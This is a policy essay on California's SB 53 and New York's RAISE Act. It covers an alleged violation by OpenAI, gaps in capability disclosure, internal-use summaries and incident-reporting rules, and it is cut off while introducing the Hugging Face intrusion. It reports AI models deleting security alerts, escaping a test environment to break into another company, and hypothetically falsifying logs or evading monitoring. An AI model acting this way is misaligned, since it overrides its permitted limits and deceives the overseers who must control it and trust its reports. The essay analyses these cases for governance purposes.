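In SB 53's second month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. The dispute is about what follows from a High rating.

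A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risk at each level in one column and the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

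Midas concluded that the High rating alone triggered the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. In the system card, it had already called its wording ambiguous and promised to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

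OpenAI's reading is defensible, because the safeguards in the table are meant to address the risks beside them. But a reader checking what the company had promised would naturally look in the safeguards column, where the condition doesn't appear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the documents were ambiguous. Midas added that if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

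Even on OpenAI's reading, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- In an exercise that involved evading a network's defenses, the model found a stray key, got into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had triggered.
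- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only after it happens, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. If Midas is right about the wording, OpenAI has nearly conceded the rest of the complaint.

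A court would have to decide what OpenAI's own table required it to do. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original bill set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

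The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nolan (2026) reported no enforcement action when she returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the missing safeguards were now. That incident involved newer models, so their autonomy doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it in February, but it does make OpenAI's lack of a good test look more serious.

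OpenAI changed its designated framework under SB 53 to the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The difference matters for OpenAI's strongest promise. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level, which is above "High", until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its third tier of cyber capability in nearly the same words as the Critical level, but it contains no explicit promise to halt. It provides only that OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable.

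Several experts told Nolan that the models that attacked Hugging Face appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not directly answer the question of whether they had. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported the experts, but he pointed out that one version requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute.

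If the experts are right and OpenAI continued development anyway, it may have broken a promise without violating SB 53. The attorney general could argue that the two frameworks should be read together, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. Or the state could argue that the promise misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that an upcoming model, Astra, may have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SB 53 requires OpenAI to publicly justify the new wording only if the Preparedness Framework counts as part of the framework the law requires it to publish.

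## What must be disclosed about models before release

The AI 2027 authors want the public to hear, for example, if a company's testers discover that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks without help, and if several hundred copies of that model are writing the company's software a month later.

The discovery of a dangerous capability matters to outsiders because they may soon face the same capability in the hands of customers, rival companies or thieves. Internal use of a model matters because it affects how fast the company's research goes and how much damage a misbehaving model could do inside the company. Either can happen without the other, since a company can restrict access to a model that did alarmingly well in a test, and its staff can come to depend on a model that nobody has tested for that capability.

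*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists measurements that would help outsiders understand what a company's AI models can do and how the company uses them. Scores on tests of coding, running experiments and managing research would show what the models can do. Outsiders could learn how the company uses them from how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people, how often a person reviews the AI's work, and how the number of human researchers is changing. Fist and colleagues found almost no US legal requirement to publish any of this, or to reveal how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

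Companies can also use their models internally for things other than research. In the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret*, Kokotajlo imagined lawyers asking the AI for help against lawsuits, security staff asking which employees might be leaking, and communications staff asking how to beat the company's critics. He thought the company would have to decide which of these uses to allow and whether to track them. Few of these uses would pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, so even a conscientious company could leave them out of everything it sends to the state.

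### Public reporting starts at deployment

Both laws require a public transparency report only when a company deploys a model. Neither requires a company to announce a dangerous capability it has observed in an unreleased model.

California's legislators seem to have had such capabilities in mind. In the findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, they wrote that greater awareness of what frontier models can do would benefit public trust, and that incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. But if a test shows that a model could carry out a devastating cyberattack, and the model attacks nobody, the incident rules ordinarily don't require the company to report anything, because a capability alone is not an incident.

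A large developer's published framework covers unreleased models, but readers can learn from it only what the company plans to do if a model reaches a threshold, not whether one already has.

New York also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so this duty begins before release. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to mention any models.

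The ban on misleading statements helps a little more. Suppose a journalist asks in March whether the company has a model that can attack networks on its own. The company may decline to comment, but a false denial could violate either law, because the capability bears directly on catastrophic risk. Journalists might learn something from a refusal, unless the company refuses all such questions.

### A timeline for one model

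In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He listed no cases to support the range, but it is still useful for seeing how the laws would work in practice.

The following hypothetical timeline is set in 2027, when both laws will be in force, and concerns a large frontier developer that sends its summaries to the states at the end of each quarter. The company tests its new model as soon as training ends, so it observes the capability almost as soon as it emerges. It first tells the public about the capability on the day of release.

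| Date in 2027 | Inside the company | What the states receive | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Testers find that the model can run research projects lasting weeks without help | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 February | Thousands of copies start doing AI research | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March | Safety staff finish an assessment of the risk from this use | Nothing | Nothing |
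| 31 March | The research continues | A confidential summary of the assessment | Nothing |
| 1 May, if the gap is three months | The company releases the model | No further summary yet | The transparency report |
| 1 November, if the gap is nine months | The company releases the model | By now, summaries of any further assessments, sent in June and September | The transparency report |

The company uses the model for 75 days in the short version, and 259 days in the long one, before the public hears of it. Under the measure Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, the public would hear of it in February, provided the company's safety plan listed this capability as a major one.

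State officials don't necessarily hear about a model much earlier than the public. If the safety staff finish their assessment on 1 April instead of 10 March, the assessment misses the first summary and goes into the one due on 30 June. In the three-month version, the public would learn about the model two months before the states received the assessment.

The transparency report also would not show how long the public had been waiting. It must include the model's release date, but it need not include when the company first observed a capability or began using the model internally. Outsiders would therefore have trouble checking Kokotajlo's range even after the release.

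A few months matter because the models improve quickly. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human. Fist and colleagues estimate that this length doubles roughly every seven months. On that trend, a model that is *t* months ahead of the public one can handle tasks 2^(*t*/7) times as long, or about 1.3 times for a three-month gap and 2.4 times for a nine-month gap. If automated research cut the doubling time to three months, a nine-month delay would conceal a model that can handle tasks eight times as long.

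### What "any assessment" leaves open

Section 22757.12(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires the confidential summaries in the timeline. It is the law's only provision for regular reports on how a company uses unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Companies can submit the summaries through an online portal that also accepts incident reports and is described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

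This provision requires a company to summarize the assessments it has made, but not to make any. The duty to assess comes mainly from the company's own framework, where the company must describe how it assesses the risk from internal use. It must then follow that framework. A company that commits to assessing every new model before staff use it must do so, but one that commits to an assessment only when senior managers think it necessary can go much longer without one.

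SB 53 doesn't define "assessment" either. A report by the safety team plainly counts as one, but an engineer's message that the new model keeps switching off its logs may not. A test showing that a model triples the speed of AI research is even less certain to count, because the company could call it a measurement of capability rather than an assessment of catastrophic risk. AI 2027 would rank that test result among the most important facts about the company.

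"Internal use" is also undefined. It surely covers a model that does research for the company. Lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a model the company is only testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they write in their summaries of internal use. A large developer's transparency report must summarize the results of its assessments and the role of outside evaluators, but the law has no such list for the internal-use summaries. It doesn't expressly require a company to name the model, describe what it can do or say how many copies are at work. Cal OES does not have to approve the company's schedule for these summaries. A court would probably not accept one summary every five years as reasonable, but a yearly summary would be harder to challenge, and a year is longer than Kokotajlo's entire estimated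 gap.

### Why the duty may reward a company that assesses less

Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the legal research organization LawAI, warn against this kind of rule in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and no law sets a minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less carefully.

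For example, one company might spend months testing whether its internal model can escape monitoring, find that it sometimes can, and have to send the state a summary of that result. A competitor might only ask two engineers whether they are worried, record that they aren't, and send the state a one-sentence reassurance. The competitor would comply at least as easily, and its disclosure would make its model look safer.

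The strength of this incentive depends on what a company loses by reporting. Cal OES keeps the summaries confidential, so a bad result does not immediately drive away customers or draw public criticism. The company also has its own reasons to find out whether a model might sabotage its work. But a written finding can still harm the company, because once it knows that its model can evade monitoring, it can no longer claim in good faith that the monitoring is reliable. I expect the incentive to weaken marginal assessments more than it stops companies from assessing at all.

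Enforcement is also difficult. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, but only Cal OES can see that a summary is missing, and only people inside the company can know that it never made the assessment. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company failed to send a summary, but would probably need an employee to reveal that there was an assessment to summarize.

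### How the assessments became confidential

According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a large developer to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer would have set the schedule for these assessments, in days, in its published safety protocol, so readers could have noticed when one was late. It could have redacted trade secrets and security details if it described and justified the redactions.

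The July bill had the same weakness as the final law, because it also covered "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard. It might have given companies an even stronger incentive to assess less, because a bad result would have gone on their websites. But the committee's amendments that month added yearly outside audits from 2030, which could have caught a company that skipped the assessments promised in its protocol.

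Those July amendments also came fairly close to a rule about capabilities. They required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds, but this disclosure was part of the transparency report, so it would still have come at deployment.

The amendments of 5 September 2025 replaced publication of the assessments with confidential summaries for the state. Cal OES therefore receives less detail than the public might have read on a company's website under the July bill, redactions aside. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

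Only personnel with a specific need to know may read what Cal OES receives, and the summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list the summaries among the documents they may share. An official could argue that someone outside Cal OES has a "specific need to know", but that omission makes the argument risky.

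The summaries will not appear in anonymous form either, because the yearly report that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 covers only critical safety incidents. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law still covers the right models, but it has no express right to see the summaries. It may have to give that advice without the state's best evidence about the newest models.

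### What the RAISE Act requires

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duty. A large frontier developer must send the new office in DFS a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The uncertainty about "any assessment" therefore exists in New York too, but the office has more power over the schedule and more freedom to share what it learns.

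| Summaries of internal use | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company requests and the office accepts |
| Who may read them | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorized to know |
| Sharing with other government bodies | No express power | At the office's discretion; it must consider sending them to the attorney general |
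| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly report by the agency | Covers critical safety incidents only | Covers incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, from 2028 |

New York's summaries could be much more useful than California's because New York's office has the power to share them. If a company reported that an internal model had learned to evade its monitoring, the New York office could alert federal officials. It could also mention a general trend in its yearly report, as long as it revealed no trade secrets and did not endanger security.

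New York's office might be able to require notice of new capabilities. The statute allows it to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A company could object that considering a requirement is different from imposing one, or that a rule about capabilities goes beyond what legislators intended. But the office also has a general power to make rules, so it could plausibly require such notice. California gave Cal OES no comparable power.

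New York's territorial limit matters especially before release, because the law clearly applies once a model is on sale to New Yorkers. Until then, a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its San Francisco office may fall outside the law. If researchers in a New York office help develop the model, the law applies from the start.

The exemption from public-records requests also cites the wrong section. It refers to assessments of internal use reported under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to report them is in section 1422. Someone could request the summaries and argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, but that argument would probably fail because the statute elsewhere provides for companies to submit the summaries confidentially.

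### The argument over confidentiality

California's constitution required legislators to justify this limit on public access. They said that publishing the assessments might endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. This is plausible, because an honest assessment of whether a model can escape its controls will describe the weak points in those controls, and an attacker or a later model could use that description.

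Confidentiality may also improve the assessments, because managers will be more willing to commission a study that might go badly if journalists and competitors cannot read it. Arnold and Llerena's point about incentives supports this argument, since publication would make finding a problem more damaging to the company.

Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, to assure companies that their intellectual property will stay private, but they object that some states restrict sharing even within government. They expect the federal government to take the lead on threats to national security, because states often lack the money, expertise and political legitimacy. A summary that stays in a state agency would then never reach the people most able to act on it. The criticism applies well to California but not to New York, where the office may pass the summaries on.

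Arnold and Llerena think the laws concentrate too much on deployment. A company is likely to be the first and most sophisticated user of its own models, and may run them internally with fewer safeguards than it applies to the versions customers use. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as AI speeds up research and as companies develop capabilities useful for both defense and attack. They consider this gap as much a problem for democracy as for safety, a view close to Kokotajlo's.

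The legislature's reason for secrecy does not justify keeping everything secret. Instructions for evading a monitoring system should stay confidential, but a company can disclose that a model reached its cyber threshold on 1 February without revealing any. The July bill would have let companies redact dangerous details and publish the rest, as SB 53 still does for frameworks and transparency reports. Even a bare notice carries some risk, because thieves could learn from it which company has a model worth stealing. That risk is a reason to allow a short delay while the company improves its security, but it hardly justifies withholding the notice until release.

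Outside readers can also notice things that officials miss, since most of the relevant experts do not work for a government. Arnold and Llerena point out that after OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion, academics, policy experts and employees of several AI companies quickly raised questions about how it had happened. Outside experts cannot ask such questions about a summary that only a few people at Cal OES may read.

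Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, though they would reserve some sensitive information for the federal government. They doubt that disclosing industry-wide measurements would help competitors much, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably know them already. Still, they would legally require public disclosure only of information about risk management, and would ask companies to publish capability scores and the gap between internal and public models voluntarily. The AI 2027 authors want more than this, though Fist and colleagues share many of their worries.

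The federal government has tried to collect information about models in development. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to gather information privately from AI developers. According to Fist and colleagues, officials proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it. A federal bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially accelerate or automate AI research. Neither state law requires a report based on a capability alone.

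### What companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI did roughly what Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for two years earlier. It announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the capability or the pause, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

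The announcement came about a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to show that it was being careful. It is good evidence that a company can disclose a dangerous capability before release without publishing instructions for attackers, but weaker evidence that companies will do so without outside scrutiny.

Reports of the announcement also differ on how certain OpenAI was. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Astra had hit the threshold, while Axios reported that it may have reached it. A law requiring notice would have to specify how certain a company must be. If companies had to give notice only once they were sure, they could keep testing for months without disclosing anything. It would be better to require notice when a company can no longer rule the capability out, the standard OpenAI used when it decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

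Anthropic has published a different kind of information, about how well its models do research. Fist and colleagues describe findings that, over eight months, the models became much better at open-ended tasks that the company's technical staff work on. In a separate project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

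Such results give outsiders some idea of how much research AI could take over, and neither state law requires companies to publish them. But Fist and colleagues think much of the crucial information remains inside the companies, such as how much reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves the models.

A company could also keep its strongest model for internal use only, perhaps because the model had proved too hard to control. Neither law would then require a public transparency report on that model, however long the company used it. The states would still receive summaries of any assessments the company chose to make or had promised in its framework, but neither law would require anyone to disclose their contents to the public.

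## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state even if the model involved has never left the company. New York copied California's definition, so the same four kinds of event count in both states:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
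2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a company may have to report before anyone is hurt. Theft, catastrophe and loss of control are reportable only after they have caused harm.

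### What each kind covers

The theft or alteration of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to injury or death, though harm to one person is enough. Suppose thieves copy a model in March and use it in October to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable in October at the earliest, after the thieves have had the model for seven months. Even then, the company has to learn that the attackers used its model, and it can't monitor a stolen copy.

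Harm from a catastrophic risk is the only category that covers a customer who misuses a model, and the only one in which property damage alone can count. The statutes don't make clear how much harm is required. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent for a stadium attack that went wrong and killed four people, a prosecutor could argue that the risk came about, because the model helped people release a weapon that could foreseeably have killed hundreds. The company could answer that a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries comes about only when more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt. If the police arrested the terrorists before the attack, there would be no harm, and the company would have nothing to report on either reading.

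Neither law defines loss of control. The phrase surely covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after the company tries to stop it, but an agent that ignores one instruction and then obeys the next might only have malfunctioned. The harm also has to be physical, so if an escaped model stole $200 million from bank accounts, the theft would not count as loss of control under the statute. It would probably also be too small to count as a catastrophe.

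The deception category applies only when a model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count, and neither does openly refusing to stop. It also excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because testers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a company that had to report every deception they elicited would have a reason to run fewer tests. But if a model tampers with its monitoring during an ordinary test of coding ability, the company may still have to report it.

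The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose an agent doing research inside the company edits its log to hide that it skipped a tedious check. It has deceived its developer, but the skipped check may threaten nobody. The case for reporting is much stronger if the agent edits the log to hide that it has given itself access to the model weights. The company makes this judgment first, and neither statute gives it a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A company could even argue that it already knew the model falsified logs, so one more falsified log does not show any increase. The wording allows this argument, although legislators can't have wanted to excuse the companies whose models deceive them most often.

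California has already had to apply the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion, which it said did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### How legislators narrowed the list

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered much more than the version that passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the earlier definitions in its analysis of the 8 July bill, and the 5 September amendments changed them to the final ones.

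| Kind of event | Bill on 8 July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident or a connected course of conduct | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
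| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The change to the catastrophe category went in both directions. Legislators halved the number of casualties, but they dropped harm that builds up over a connected series of events. They also dropped cyberattacks in which the model merely assists a human attacker. The July bill had applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, and the final law makes reports compulsory only for frontier models. (California "encourages" companies to report incidents with other foundation models.)

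In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new requirement of actual harm among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Yet in the same analysis, the committee described the purpose of incident reports as catching potential harms before they become catastrophes. The final law does not require developers to report one such potential harm, a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone.

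The July wording was too broad. Read literally, it covered an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, and any model that hid a trivial shortcut from its developer. Dozens of such reports could have made a serious one easy to miss. But legislators could have fixed this by requiring reports of theft and loss of control only when they materially increased catastrophic risk, as they did for deception. The state would then have learned of the worst near misses before anyone was injured.

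The first version of New York's law also covered near misses. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it defined a "safety incident" to include events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, and it required companies to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses California's definition.

### When the clock starts

In California, a developer must report to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified text. The statute doesn't define discovery. A company might notice a strange event, learn a week later that it injured someone, and conclude another week later that its model was responsible. It could argue that it discovered the *critical safety incident* only when it reached that conclusion.

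In the New York State Senate's text, the 72-hour reporting period runs "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The law doesn't say that the earlier of the two governs, but the second would be nearly useless otherwise. On that reading, a company that has enough facts to support a reasonable belief can't extend the deadline by delaying its determination. Berman and Oberfield, who described the governor's agreement in December 2025, mentioned only the determination. A rule based on that alone would have been much easier to evade.

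In both states, a developer that learns an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must also tell an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. It must still send the ordinary report, which is due to Cal OES within 15 days, according to the Assembly committee, or to the New York office within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

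The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. In the committee's own example, a company detects that its model has helped develop a biological weapon, and the committee expected it to alert law enforcement immediately. But if nobody has used the weapon, it has caused no harm, and the model may not have deceived anyone at the company. On a strict reading, the rule would then not apply until the weapon had hurt someone. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and a court might stretch the definition of a critical safety incident to fit the example, but legislators should not have left the case in doubt.

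### An injury in a data center

A hypothetical company based in San Francisco runs a data center near Buffalo, New York. Its unreleased model controls the power and cooling equipment there. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a machine that should be off restarts and burns a technician. The company disconnects the model within minutes but doesn't know why the machine restarted. Some engineers suspect a faulty switch, and others suspect a human operator.

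At 3 p.m. on Thursday 4 March, an engineer finds a log showing that the model restarted the machine after a supervisor had ordered it to stop. A few colleagues think the model never received the order. At 5 p.m. on Monday 8 March, after a week of investigation, the safety team concludes that the company lost control of the model and that this caused the injury.

| If the clock starts with | New York's deadline | California's deadline |
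|---|---|---|
| The accident on 1 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 16 March |
| The log found on 4 March | 7 March, 3 p.m. | 19 March |
| The conclusion on 8 March | 11 March, 5 p.m. | 23 March |

The accident alone probably doesn't start the reporting period in either state, because on 1 March the company has no good evidence that the model was responsible. The log probably starts it in New York, because it gives the company grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even though some engineers still have doubts. The New York report is therefore due on Sunday 7 March, a day before the investigation ends. In California, the company could fairly argue that it discovered the incident only on 8 March. Cal OES might then receive its report on 23 March, more than two weeks after New York.

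The engineer might also notice on 4 March that a second copy of the model controls similar machines elsewhere and is ignoring orders to shut down. If technicians are working beside those machines, the company would have until 3 p.m. on 5 March to alert a suitable authority.

### What a report contains and who may read it

Both states require a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The company in Buffalo could do this in a few lines, stating that on 1 March a model in internal use restarted a machine against a supervisor's order and burned a technician, and that the company considers this a loss of control causing bodily injury.

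The statutes don't expressly require the company to say which model was involved, whether it is still running or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they also don't prescribe an investigation or specify what evidence a company must keep. Logs are often the best evidence of an AI incident, and routine deletion could destroy them before an official asks for them. A company that learns more after it files "may" amend its report, but neither law expressly requires it to. New York's office can partly fix this, because it may consider rules requiring further information after an incident.

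Members of the public can file reports too, and Cal OES accepts them through the same online portal that developers use. This follows the working group's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. A hospital that suffers an AI-driven attack may well know about the injury before the developer does. Each agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review public ones, so the hospital's report might go unreviewed. New York's office opened its own portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

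Neither state lets the public obtain incident reports through public-records requests, though a company may publish its own. Officials can read the reports and share them. Before forwarding a report, Cal OES or California's attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office *may* consider the same risks, and the statute also directs it to consider reasons for sharing, such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger.

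In the Buffalo case, New York could therefore forward the report to California on 7 March. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. California might find it harder to send reports to New York. Its statute permits sharing with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether that includes agencies of other states.

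### The yearly summaries

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin on 1 January 2028 and go to the governor, the leaders of both houses and the heads of two technology committees. They must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Both agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

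Neither statute expressly requires the agency to put its summary online, although the Assembly committee described California's as something the state would publish. The summaries may also contain little, because so few companies train frontier models that a detail such as a technician burned in a data center could easily identify the company. To protect anonymity, an agency might write only that it reviewed one loss-of-control incident. Legislators could then learn that such incidents happen, but other developers could not learn how to prevent the next one.

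The summaries are also slow. The Buffalo accident would first appear in the reports due from January 2028, ten months after it happened.

### When a federal rule can take the place of the state's

Either agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules. The federal requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the agency. It then complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates state law if it fails to meet it.

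Because a guidance document can qualify, a state could make voluntary federal advice enforceable against any company that chose this route. But the two states might not accept the same documents. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would match California's but would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72-hour deadline.

Cooley notes that New York requires companies on the federal route to send its office copies of their reports at the same time. California has no such requirement. If every developer there took the federal route, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports, and its yearly summary would be empty because it covers only incidents the agency has reviewed.

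### Three days or fifteen

The AI Futures Project wants companies to tell the authorities about serious incidents within days. New York's deadline meets that demand for the incidents it covers. California's is slower, though it gives companies more time to get the facts right.

The concern about accuracy is reasonable. In the first three days, the people who best understand an incident are usually busy containing it, and their early theories are often wrong. In Buffalo, a report sent on the first afternoon might have wrongly blamed a switch. Officials who receive several mistaken alarms may take the next report less seriously. A company that has to file quickly may also have its lawyers remove everything uncertain from the report.

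New York requires very little within its three-day deadline. The company needs only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred and a few plain sentences, which it can amend later. California's fifteen days would be easier to defend if the state required a thorough account, but it requires the same four items. New York's deadline is therefore better. It would be better still if companies also had to send a full account after a month or so, because officials would then get an early warning followed by accurate information to learn from.

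A three-day reporting deadline helps little if the agency takes thirty days to read the report or doesn't act on it. Neither law expressly lets the agency order a company to switch off a model after an incident. Officials can alert the police or federal authorities, and perhaps warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, and they say California must decide early how to sort incoming reports.

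If AI speeds up AI research as much as AI 2027 predicts, a company could make far more progress before a reporting deadline than it could today. For example, if research ran at ten times its present speed, a company would do 30 days' worth of today's research within New York's 72 hours and 150 days' worth within California's 15 days. At fifty times, the figures would be 150 days and a little over two years. By the time Cal OES read about an incident, the company might have replaced the model involved with a much more capable one trained with the same methods.

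The wait for the yearly summary would be far worse. If research moved at ten times its present speed, the ten months between the Buffalo accident and the first summaries would contain more than eight years of research at today's pace.

Shorter deadlines would not help with the failures the AI 2027 authors fear most, because both deadlines depend on what the company knows. If a model deceives its developer and nobody notices for six months, the company has discovered nothing and has no reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the 72 hours begin only after those six months.

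## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the incident definition

California's definition of a critical safety incident had its first big test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

### What happened

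OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, a set of problems called ExploitGym that involve exploiting software flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because it wanted to see the most they could do.

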